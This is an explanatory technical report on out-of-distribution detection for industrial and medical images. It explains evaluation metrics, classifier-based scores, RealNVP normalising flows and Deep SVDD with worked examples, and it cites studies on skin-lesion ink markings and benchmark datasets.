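# Normalising flows and Deep SVDD as out-of-distribution detectors for industrial and medical images

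## Unfamiliar images, kinds of detector and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign one of their known classes to any image they are given. For example, a network that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant will also give a photograph of a shoe one of those labels. Some detectors use signals from the classifier itself. Others, such as normalising flows and deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), are separate models that learn only what normal images look like. A normalising flow, such as RealNVP, assigns every image a probability density. Deep SVDD maps normal images close to one point and measures how far from that point a new image lands.

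An unfamiliar input can differ only slightly from familiar ones. For example, surgeons mark skin with violet ink, which then shows up in photographs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes how this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without a marking. The classifier correctly classified 84.1% of the moles as benign without ink but only 45.8% with it, a difference of about 41 false alarms. Cropping the ink out of the photographs raised the figure to 97.2%.

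The researchers suspected that many melanomas in the training set had carried ink markings, in which case the network had already been trained on ink and had learned to associate it with cancer. To reduce this problem, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, went through a public collection of skin images by hand and trained classifiers only on those without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then used the inked images as the inputs a detector should flag. Accuracy still fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple markings.

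### New content and changed appearance

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a source that differs in content or appearance. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and labels Y. In a semantic shift, a class appears that the training data lacked, so both the labels and the images change. In a covariate shift, only the images change. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs, for which a photograph of a frog is a semantic shift and a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent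 axes, so a driving system may encounter an unknown kind of vehicle, familiar streets at night, or both at once.

Ink on skin is a covariate shift, because the lesion under it is still benign or malignant, but ink can be a semantic shift in another task. Anthony and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs of metal nuts, where the classes are kinds of defect, such as bent or scratched. They count an ink stain on a nut as a semantic shift, because it is a kind of defect that was not in the training data.

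Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection aims to detect only new classes, because a good classifier should cope with changes in appearance. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject any input that differs from its training data. Anthony and colleagues argue for this exception because an artefact can hide the cues a diagnosis depends on, and a correct answer on such an image is correct only by luck. The results for the marked moles support their argument, since all 107 were benign and the classifier still got more than half of them wrong.

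Benchmarks further divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from the training data, and far-OOD, which are easy, but they define the two differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, calls a dataset near-OOD if only its classes are new and far-OOD if its style is plainly different as well. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) contains photographs of 3.1 million small objects in an industrial sorting machine. For a classifier of almonds, other foods are near-OOD, non-food items such as glass and stones are far-OOD, and pictures from unrelated public collections form a third grade, "extreme".

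Medical images fit these schemes badly. If a classifier trained on magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of the brain receives a computed tomography (CT) scan of the same patient, the diagnosis has not changed, so a strict reading of the OpenOOD scheme makes this only covariate shift. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) classes it as near-OOD because the classifier is unlikely to be reliable on it, and reserves far-OOD for other parts of the body, such as the heart. Hong and colleagues add a third kind of shift, contextual shift, for a wrong imaging method or a wrong organ, and would reject such inputs outright. Near-OOD results from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

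### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each input one number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. A high score means "familiar" in some papers and "unfamiliar" in others. In the examples here it means "unfamiliar", so the detector flags an image when its score exceeds the threshold.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold changes. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, this area is the probability that a random OOD input receives a more unfamiliar score than a random ID input.

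Suppose three clean skin photographs score 1, 3 and 6, and three inked ones score 4, 7 and 9. There are nine ways to pair an inked photograph with a clean one:

| | Clean, score 1 | Clean, score 3 | Clean, score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inked, score 4 | higher | higher | lower |
| Inked, score 7 | higher | higher | higher |
| Inked, score 9 | higher | higher | higher |

The inked photograph scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) If the two groups exchange scores, so that the inked photographs have 1, 3 and 6 and the clean ones 4, 7 and 9, only one pair is in the right order, the inked 6 against the clean 4, and the AUROC drops to 1/9, or 0.11. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, whereas one with a value well below 0.5 separates the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round. Changing the sign of every score would fix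 this, but the operator would need OOD examples to discover the problem, and the next kind of OOD input might need the opposite sign.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. The false positive rate at 95% true positives, often written FPR@95, measures performance at a single threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that it then accepts by mistake. Lower is better. In the first example above, three clean photographs are too few to accept exactly 95%, so the threshold is set just above 6 to accept all three. The detector then also accepts the inked photograph with score 4, which makes the false positive rate one in three. "Positive" here means ID, as in OpenOOD, but other papers, including the one by Gutbrod and colleagues, treat OOD as the positive class. AUROC is the same either way,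 provided the sign of the score changes too.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. The simplest detector they tried had an AUROC of 0.90, but at the 95% setting it accepted about 68% of the house numbers.

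Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, so both allow fair comparisons between test sets of different sizes but are a poor guide to daily use. If one photograph in a thousand carries ink and the detector accepts 95% of the clean ones, staff will look at about fifty false alarms for every inked photograph, even if the detector catches every inked one.

### What a detector reads

The detector in that house-number test was the maximum softmax probability, which needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. The network doing the actual job, here called the task classifier, turns an image x into a list of features f(x), the activations of its last hidden layer. For each class c it then computes a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities:

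$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k^\top f(x) + b_k)}$$

The weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$ come from training. The score is the largest of these probabilities:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c \; p(y=c \mid x)$$

The score is the classifier's highest class probability, so a lesion with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03 scores 0.97, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.55. Images with low scores count as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Because exponentials grow fast, small differences between the classifier's sums become large differences in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given pure random noise, the probability of its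 most probable digit averaged 91%. That number is useless as a measure of confidence, but the score still ranked noise against digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

Lee and colleagues looked one step further back, at the features. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis score of a new image is its negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

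$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more along features that vary less among the training images. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 2 units from the class mean along the first has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

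Apart from a constant and a factor of two, M(x) is the logarithm of a Gaussian density fitted to the nearest class. On the house-number test, this score alone raised the AUROC to 0.94. Lee and colleagues raised it to 0.99 by adding a small perturbation to each input and combining the scores of several layers, with weights fitted on validation images. Across several medical imaging studies, Hong and colleagues find that the Mahalanobis score does well when the organ or the imaging method is wrong, but poorly when the disease is new. A simpler related method measures the distance from the new image's features to their nearest neighbours among the training images, without using means or covariances.

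Maximum softmax probability is a confidence-based detector, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are feature-based. All of them are classifier-based, in the sense that they compute the score from the task classifier. A separately trained detector has its own network and learns from ID images alone, usually without labels. There are three common designs:

- Density models, normalising flows among them, estimate how probable an image is. They follow from a definition that Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, state formally: an anomaly is a point where the density of normal data falls below some threshold. The true density is unknown, so the model has to learn it from examples.
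- One-class models, such as Deep SVDD, learn a boundary around the normal data.
- Reconstruction models compress or corrupt an image and rebuild it, and the error of the rebuilt version serves as the score. The idea is that a model which has practised only on normal images will rebuild others badly.

Papers use different names for the type of detector Deep SVDD is. It outputs a distance from a centre, and nothing in its training turns that distance into a probability density, so it is not a density model, although it is often listed with flows. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) therefore puts it under one-class classification, separate from density estimation. So do Ruff and colleagues, whose first author also led the paper that introduced the method. OpenOOD calls it "distance-based". Anthony and colleagues call it "classifier-based" because it is a one-class classifier, though it does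 not use their task classifier. From here on, "classifier-based" refers only to detectors that use the task classifier, and Deep SVDD is called a separately trained one-class model.

Their terms "internal" and "external" correspond roughly to classifier-based and separately trained, except for the RealNVP flow in their comparison. They list it as "external", but they fitted it to features from a hidden layer of the task classifier, with one flow for each class. It is a density model with its own weights, but all its input comes from the task classifier.

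### Four image collections

ISIC (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) is a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Anthony and colleagues trained on 25,266 of its images and used 2,358 with ink and 8,964 with colour charts as OOD inputs. They also trained on 5,213 images from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to tell enlarged hearts from normal findings. For this task, they made OOD inputs by pasting in squares that cover 1% of the picture.

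MVTec AD and VisA are industrial inspection datasets. MVTec AD has 5,354 images in 15 categories of products and materials, and VisA has 10,821 images in 12 categories. In both, the task is to decide whether the item in the image is good or defective.

In the standard use of MVTec AD, a detector works on one category at a time and trains only on flawless examples. The test images show the same kind of object, some with a scratch or a dent, and the detector's only task is to find these defects. There are no classes to tell apart, so there is no task classifier or softmax output, and Yang and colleagues could not run the classifier-based methods of OpenOOD on MVTec AD. A detector that supports a skin classifier must instead accept all the variety within several known classes and reject images that belong to none of them. Medical models trained on healthy scans to detect disease resemble the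 factory setting, and Hong and colleagues exclude them from OOD detection because finding the disease is the main task there too.

The anomalies also differ. A scratch is a small change in texture in an otherwise normal image, whereas a new class of object may not change the texture at all. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. Good results on scratches therefore don't show that a method can detect new classes. Krumpl and colleagues consider the good-or-defective datasets less suited to testing this kind of OOD detection because they contain so few classes.

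MVTec AD can nevertheless serve both purposes, and readers can't tell from the name alone which one a table refers to. Anthony and colleagues rebuilt two of its categories as classification tasks. Their metal-nut classifier has four classes: flawless, bent, flipped and scratched. A scratched nut is therefore ID in their task, although it is an anomaly in the standard use of the collection, and only nuts with ink on them are OOD. There are 16 inked nuts, so a single one can change the AUROC by up to six percentage points.

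## How RealNVP assigns a likelihood to an image

RealNVP is an invertible network that maps each image to a point in a space where the density has a simple formula. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as a model that can both generate images and compute how dense the training data is around a given image, though a detector needs only the density. The name stands for "real-valued non-volume preserving", because the network's layers stretch and shrink the space they act on.

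### Density and probability

A probability density gives the amount of probability per unit of length around a value. Suppose the average brightness of a clean skin photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7. The total probability is 1 and the interval is 0.1 wide, so the density is 10 inside the interval and 0 outside it. The probability of a brightness between 0.62 and 0.64 is the density times the width, or 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The probability of exactly 0.63 is zero, because a single point has no width. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive.

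Density also depends on the unit of measurement. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead, the same photographs occupy an interval 25.5 wide, which is 255 times longer, so the density is 255 times lower, at about 0.04. A normalising flow relies on this relation. It stretches and shrinks the data until they follow a simple distribution, and keeps track of the scaling factor.

For an image, density is probability per unit of volume in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so its space has D = 3,072 dimensions. Its log-likelihood is the logarithm of the density the trained model assigns to it.

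### The change-of-variables formula

Let f be an invertible function that maps an image x to a point z = f(x), and let z have a simple density p_Z, called the base density. RealNVP uses a standard normal distribution as the base density, so the components of z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

In one dimension, f maps a short interval of width dx around x to an interval of width |f′(x)| dx around z. Because f is invertible, the two intervals contain the same data points and so the same probability:

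$$p(x)\,dx = p_Z(f(x))\;|f'(x)|\,dx$$

Dividing by dx gives the density of x. In D dimensions, the Jacobian matrix J(x) takes the place of the slope f′(x). Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which z_i changes with x_j. As Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the function changes the volume of a small neighbourhood. Taking logarithms gives the formula that every flow uses:

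$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\,\lvert\det J(x)\rvert$$

With a standard normal base, the first term equals −½‖z‖² minus a constant, so it is highest for images that f maps close to the origin. If training maximised this term alone, f could shrink all images towards the origin. The second term prevents this because it falls as f shrinks the space around an image. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) point out in *NICE*, the predecessor of RealNVP, that contraction could otherwise raise the likelihood without limit, and that the determinant exactly offsets the gain.

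The simplest flow, f(x) = ax with a positive a, illustrates the balance. For data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log-likelihood is −½a²v + log a, plus a constant. This is highest at a = 1/√v, so the flow stretches data with a standard deviation of 0.1 tenfold, to a standard deviation of 1. RealNVP is fitted in the same way, but its function can be nonlinear.

### An affine coupling layer

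An ordinary neural network is unsuitable as f because it generally has no inverse and its Jacobian determinant is slow to compute. For a photograph with 3,072 numbers, the Jacobian has more than nine million entries, and the time needed to compute a general determinant grows with the cube of D. RealNVP avoids both problems by building f from affine coupling layers.

The layer splits its input into two parts, x_a and x_b, and copies x_a to the output unchanged. A neural network reads x_a and computes two numbers for every element of x_b, a scale s and a shift t. The layer then transforms x_b with them:

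$$z_a = x_a, \qquad z_b = x_b \odot \exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)$$

The sign ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The factor exp(s) is always positive, so the layer never multiplies by zero and the step is reversible:

$$x_a = z_a, \qquad x_b = (z_b - t(z_a)) \odot \exp(-s(z_a))$$

To undo the layer, one feeds the unchanged half into the same network and gets the same s and t. The network never has to run backwards, so it can be as complicated as one likes. Dinh and colleagues use deep convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

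The Jacobian of the layer has four blocks:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ \dfrac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_a} & \mathrm{diag}(\exp(s(x_a))) \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper left block is the identity matrix, because the layer copies x_a. The upper right block is zero, because z_a does not depend on x_b. The lower right block is diagonal, since each element of z_b depends on only one element of x_b. All the complicated derivatives of the network are in the lower left block. A matrix with only zeros above its diagonal is triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, so the lower left block has no effect on it. The diagonal consists of ones and the factors exp(s), which gives

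$$\log\,\lvert\det J\rvert = \sum_i s_i(x_a)$$

The network has already computed these numbers, so the determinant costs only an addition.

Take an input with two numbers, x = (1, 2), and let the "network" be s = 0.5·x₁ and t = −x₁. Then s = 0.5 and t = −1. The first number stays 1, and the second becomes

$$z_2 = 2 \cdot e^{0.5} - 1 \approx 2.297$$

The Jacobian is

$$J \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.649 & 1.649 \end{pmatrix}$$

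Its determinant is 1.649, and the logarithm of that is 0.5, the value of s. In two dimensions the standard normal log-density at z is −log(2π) − ½(z₁² + z₂²), so

$$\log p(x) \approx -1.838 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 5.278) + 0.5 \approx -4.477$$

Running the layer in reverse gives (2.297 + 1)·e^(−0.5) = 2, the original second number. The layer maps another input, (1, 0.607), to (1, 0), which is closer to the origin than the output for (1, 2). The scale is the same for both inputs because s depends only on the first number. The log-likelihood of (1, 0.607) is −1.838, so its density is about 14 times that of (1, 2).

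### From one layer to a whole image

A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so RealNVP stacks several and changes which half stays fixed. The determinant of a chain of layers is the product of their determinants, so the log-determinants add up.

A mask determines which numbers a layer copies and which it transforms, and RealNVP uses two kinds. With a checkerboard mask, the layer copies every other pixel, so the network that computes the scale and shift of each remaining pixel receives that pixel's direct neighbours as input. A channel mask works on the channels of the image, which at first are its three colours. Before applying it, RealNVP performs a "squeeze", which cuts each channel into squares of 2 by 2 pixels and distributes the four pixels of each square over four channels. A 32 × 32 image with 3 channels becomes a 16 × 16 array with 12 channels, of which the layer copies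 six and transforms six.

These steps form what Dinh and colleagues call a multi-scale architecture. At each scale except the last, the image passes through three coupling layers with checkerboard masks, a squeeze, and three layers with channel masks. Half the numbers then leave the network as finished components of z, and the other half go on to the next scale. The last scale has four checkerboard layers. For CIFAR-10, the small photographs used in the house-number test above, the network has two scales. After the first six layers, 1,536 of the 3,072 numbers are finished, and the rest go through four more layers. The output z combines both groups and has the same size as the image, as invertibility requires.

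The early exits save memory and computation, and make the network handle fine detail before coarser structure. But when the researchers replaced parts of z with random values to find out what each part encoded, even the later parts seemed to encode graphics more than concepts.

### Whole numbers and added noise

The formula for log p(x) assumes that x varies continuously, but a stored image contains only whole numbers from 0 to 255. A density model can therefore place an extremely narrow, high spike on each whole number. Its likelihood can then become arbitrarily high, even on test images, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*.

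Dequantisation fixes this by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every number. A pixel of value 37 is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 37 and 38, so a spike at 37 misses nearly all of the noisy values. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-density of the noisy image cannot exceed the logarithm of the probability the model gives the original whole numbers. For example, if a model's density is 0.8 between 37 and 37.5 and 0.2 between 37.5 and 38, the probability of the value 37 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which has a logarithm of −0.69. The average log-density is lower, at −0.92. The two are equal only if the density is constant across the interval.

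A flow computes the exact log-likelihood of the image with noise added. Averaged over the noise, this value is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the stored image. Because the noise is random, the same image receives a slightly different score each time unless the operator fixes the noise or averages over several draws.

RealNVP then rescales the noisy values and applies the logit function, log(u/(1 − u)), which maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. Without this step, the flow would have to fit a density that stops abruptly at the pixel values for black and white. The logit is invertible, so its log-determinant is added to the sum.

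### Training and bits per dimension

Training adjusts the weights of all the scale and shift networks to raise the average log-likelihood of the training images:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\log p_Z(f_\theta(x_n)) + \log\,\lvert\det J_\theta(x_n)\rvert\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and N for the number of images. This procedure is maximum likelihood. Papamakarios and colleagues show that it is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data to the model, a measure of how much the model's densities fall short of the true ones on average. Minimising the divergence doesn't require knowing the true densities, because they contribute only a constant.

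Papers usually report the result in bits per dimension. The measure divides the negative log-likelihood by the number of dimensions, and by log 2 to convert it to bits:

$$\text{bits/dim} = -\frac{\log p(x)}{D \log 2}$$

Fewer bits per dimension means a better model, provided the density is defined over pixel values on the scale from 0 to 256. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values needs 8 bits per dimension. RealNVP achieves 3.49 on CIFAR-10, or about 10,700 bits for a photograph that takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed, which corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −7,430 nats.

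As with brightness, the unit matters when comparing log-likelihoods. Dinh and colleagues reported a log-likelihood of +5,372 for NICE on the same photographs, but they had rescaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1, so one step of brightness was only 1/128 wide. Subtracting log 128 for each of the 3,072 dimensions gives about −9,534, or 4.48 bits per dimension, which is clearly worse than RealNVP's −7,430.

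Bits per dimension is an average over thousands of numbers, so a small gap can mean a large difference in density. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1, one has about 2³⁰⁷ times the density of the other. A model can also have serious faults that barely change its score. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws 99% of its samples from a bad model, such as white noise, and 1% from a good one. Its log-likelihood is at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats below that of the good model, which on CIFAR-10 is about 0.002 bits per dimension. They conclude that a generative model needs to be tested directly on its intended application, which in this report is OOD detection.

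### NICE, Glow and residual flows

NICE uses additive coupling layers, which shift the second half of the input but do not scale it. Their determinant is always 1, so they preserve volume, and a final layer multiplies each component by a learned constant. The log-determinant is therefore the same for every image, and only the position of z distinguishes a likely image from an unlikely one. In RealNVP, the log-determinant varies from image to image. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke et al., 2025) argues that this can confound an anomaly detector's scores, although it makes each layer more flexible.

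*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) keeps the affine coupling layer but drops the checkerboard masks and splits only by channel. RealNVP reorders the channels between layers in a fixed way, whereas Glow multiplies the channels at every position by the same learned invertible matrix. Glow also replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a group of images, with a learned scale and offset for each channel.

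A residual flow needs no split. In *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (Chen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), each layer computes x + g(x), where g is a network that shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least a fixed proportion. This guarantees an inverse, but the Jacobian is no longer triangular and its log-determinant becomes an infinite series. During training, Chen and colleagues compute two terms and then a random number of further ones, weighted so that the sum is an unbiased estimate of the whole series. The resulting density is therefore an estimate rather than an exact value.

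*Flow++* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2019) changed both the noise and the layers. Uniform noise requires the model to fit a box with sharp edges around each image, which is hard for a smooth network, so *Flow++* trained a second flow to generate more suitable noise. The table gives test results in bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and for 64 × 64 versions of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

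| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| NICE (converted) | 4.48 | – |
| RealNVP | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Glow | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| Residual flow | 3.28 | 3.76 |
| Flow++ | 3.08 | 3.69 |

Part of Flow++'s lead comes from the noise. In a shorter training run on CIFAR-10, going back to uniform noise worsened the result by about 0.13 bits per dimension. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to get below 3 bits per dimension on the ImageNet task, in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*. Their flow still scales and shifts, but a transformer, the type of network behind language models, computes the scale and shift of each image patch from the patches before it.

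### The likelihood as a detector

To build a detector, one trains the flow on ID images only and uses the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), as the detection score, so the detector flags images whose log-likelihood is too low. The threshold can be the one used for FPR@95, calculated on held-out ID images. In the two-number example, a threshold of 4 would flag (1, 2), which scores 4.477, and accept (1, 0.607), which scores 1.838.

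Like most separately trained detectors, a flow needs neither class labels nor OOD examples. A hospital could therefore train one on its archive of skin photographs without having a diagnosis for each or predicting what unfamiliar images might contain, such as ink, a ruler or a shoe.

In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) consider flows especially suitable because their likelihoods are tractable. Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) lack this property. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a random code and rebuilds it, and training maximises only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. It produces convincing images but provides no density for a given image.

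Autoregressive models, which predict each pixel value from the ones before it, also give an exact likelihood. In the comparison by Dinh and colleagues, the autoregressive PixelRNN reached 3.00 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, where lower is better, against 3.49 for RealNVP. Kingma and Dhariwal prefer flows mainly because autoregressive models generate images slowly, one value at a time. Slow generation does not matter for a detector, because it does not generate images.

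There was also a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. A density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so raising it around the training images lowers it somewhere else. But this constraint does not determine which images get the lower density. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report that a flow trained on pictures of clothing assigns higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

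## How Deep SVDD encloses normal images in a sphere

Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point, the centre. It is a neural version of an older method, support vector data description (SVDD). Unlike a flow, the network need not be invertible, so it can reduce the 3,072 numbers of a small photograph to 128. Its training also involves no determinant.

### The smallest sphere that holds most of the data

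Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, described a set of normal data by the sphere of smallest volume around it. A new point outside the sphere counts as an outlier. If the sphere had to contain every training point, a single photograph of a shoe among thousands of skin lesions could enlarge it a great deal. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, therefore made the method robust to outliers in the training set. In the notation of Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, the paper that introduced Deep SVDD, the older method solves

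$$\min_{R,c,\xi} \; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi_k(x_i)-c\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here R is the radius, c the centre and n the number of training points. The slack ξ_i is the amount by which the squared distance of point i from c exceeds R², and the parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily this excess is penalised. The map φ_k comes from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A sphere in the space of φ_k can correspond to a curved boundary around the original data.

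In theory, when SVDD uses the common Gaussian kernel, its boundary approaches a contour of equal density as the training set grows, so points outside it lie where normal data is rarest. But the method compares every training image with every other, which means 25 million similarities for 5,000 images, and it must store many of the images to score new ones. The user also has to supply suitable features, because similarity between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity in content.

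### Two training objectives

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed map φ_k with a neural network φ(x; W), and training adjusts the network's weights W. The soft-boundary objective keeps the radius and ν:

$$\min_{R,W} \; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\; \|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2-R^2\} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2$$

The middle term penalises images outside the sphere. The last term, known as weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and discourages large weights.

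Suppose the network has mapped ten images to squared distances of 1, 2, …, 10 from the centre, and ν is 0.25, so that νn = 2.5. Lowering R² by one unit reduces the first term of the objective by 1 and raises the penalty term by 1/2.5 = 0.4 for each image outside the sphere. Shrinking the sphere therefore lowers the objective when two images are outside, since the penalty rises by 0.8, but not when three are, since it rises by 1.2. The best R² is 8, which leaves two images outside and one on the boundary. Ruff and colleagues prove that, in general, ν is an upper limit on the share of training images outside the sphere (here 20%) and a lower limit on the share outside or on the boundary (here 30%). A user who suspects that 5% of an archive is mislabelled can set ν to 0.05.

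The one-class objective drops the radius and minimises the average squared distance of all images:

$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2$$

Every training image now contributes to the loss, including those already close to the centre. Ruff and colleagues recommend this form when nearly all the training data is normal, and most later work on Deep SVDD starts from it.

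### Pretraining, the centre and the score

Deep SVDD first trains an autoencoder on the normal images. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, compresses an image, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds it. After this training, Deep SVDD discards the decoder and uses the encoder's weights as the starting point for φ. The centre c is the mean of this network's outputs over one pass through the training images, and it stays fixed from then on. Ruff and colleagues obtained similar results with other centres, but training converged faster and more reliably with c near the initial outputs.

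Next, gradient descent minimises the chosen objective. For the soft boundary, the weights and the radius R have very different scales, so the researchers alternated between training the weights for five passes through the data with R fixed and calculating the best R for the new outputs.

The detection score of a new image is

$$s(x) = \|\phi(x;W^*)-c\|^2$$

where W* are the trained weights. With a soft boundary, one can subtract R², so that images outside the sphere have positive scores. Otherwise the operator chooses a threshold from held-out normal images, as for a flow. The trained network and the centre are all that the detector has to store.

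The reconstruction error of a pretrained autoencoder could already serve as an anomaly score. Ruff and colleagues object that this method's success depends on how strongly the autoencoder compresses. Without compression it copies every image, normal or not, and if it compresses every image to the same constant, it can only return the average image. Deep SVDD instead makes compactness part of the training objective, although the user still has to choose how many outputs the network has.

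### Hypersphere collapse

Both objectives have a useless solution in which the network maps every image to c. All distances are then zero, and so is the loss, apart from weight decay. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse because the sphere shrinks to a point. Every image gets a score of 0, so all pairs of ID and OOD images tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Three design choices make collapse possible.

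A trainable centre c would let Deep SVDD reach zero loss by mapping every image to the same point. If all its weights are zero, a network without bias terms outputs zero for every image. Training could then move c to zero too, making the whole loss zero, including weight decay. Fixing c at a nonzero value prevents this, because the loss with all weights at zero would be ‖c‖² instead of 0.

Bias terms allow collapse even with a fixed centre. A bias is a number that a unit adds to its weighted sum regardless of the input. If the last layer computes wh + b from an activation h, setting w = 0 and b = c makes the output c for every image. If an earlier layer has a bias and its weights are zero, its output is also constant, and the later layers can learn to map that constant to c.

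A unit with a bounded activation function can act as a bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), never exceeds 1. If one input to a sigmoid unit lies between 0.1 and 1 for every image, and the unit multiplies it by 100, its output is always between 0.99995 and 1. The next layer can use this near-constant as a bias. ReLU, max(0, z), has no upper bound, and its lower bound of zero is no use as a bias. Ruff and colleagues therefore fixed the centre away from zero, removed all bias terms and used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

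Maziarka, Śmieja and colleagues (2020) point out in *OneFlow* that one of these rules, leaving out biases, may lead to worse features, because biases shift a network's activations into a useful range. Later methods therefore change the training instead. According to Abu Zaid and colleagues, one adds noise and penalises outputs that vary too little within a batch, another trains the network to separate normal data from artificial anomalies close to it, and others keep the decoder, so the features must retain enough information to rebuild the image.

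### The original experiments

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both have ten classes. For each collection, they ran one experiment per class, treating that class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The network trained only on the normal class, about 6,000 images for MNIST or 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and was tested on all 10,000 test images. For example, a network trained on pictures of ships had to give cats and trucks higher scores than new ships. These anomalies are semantic shifts.

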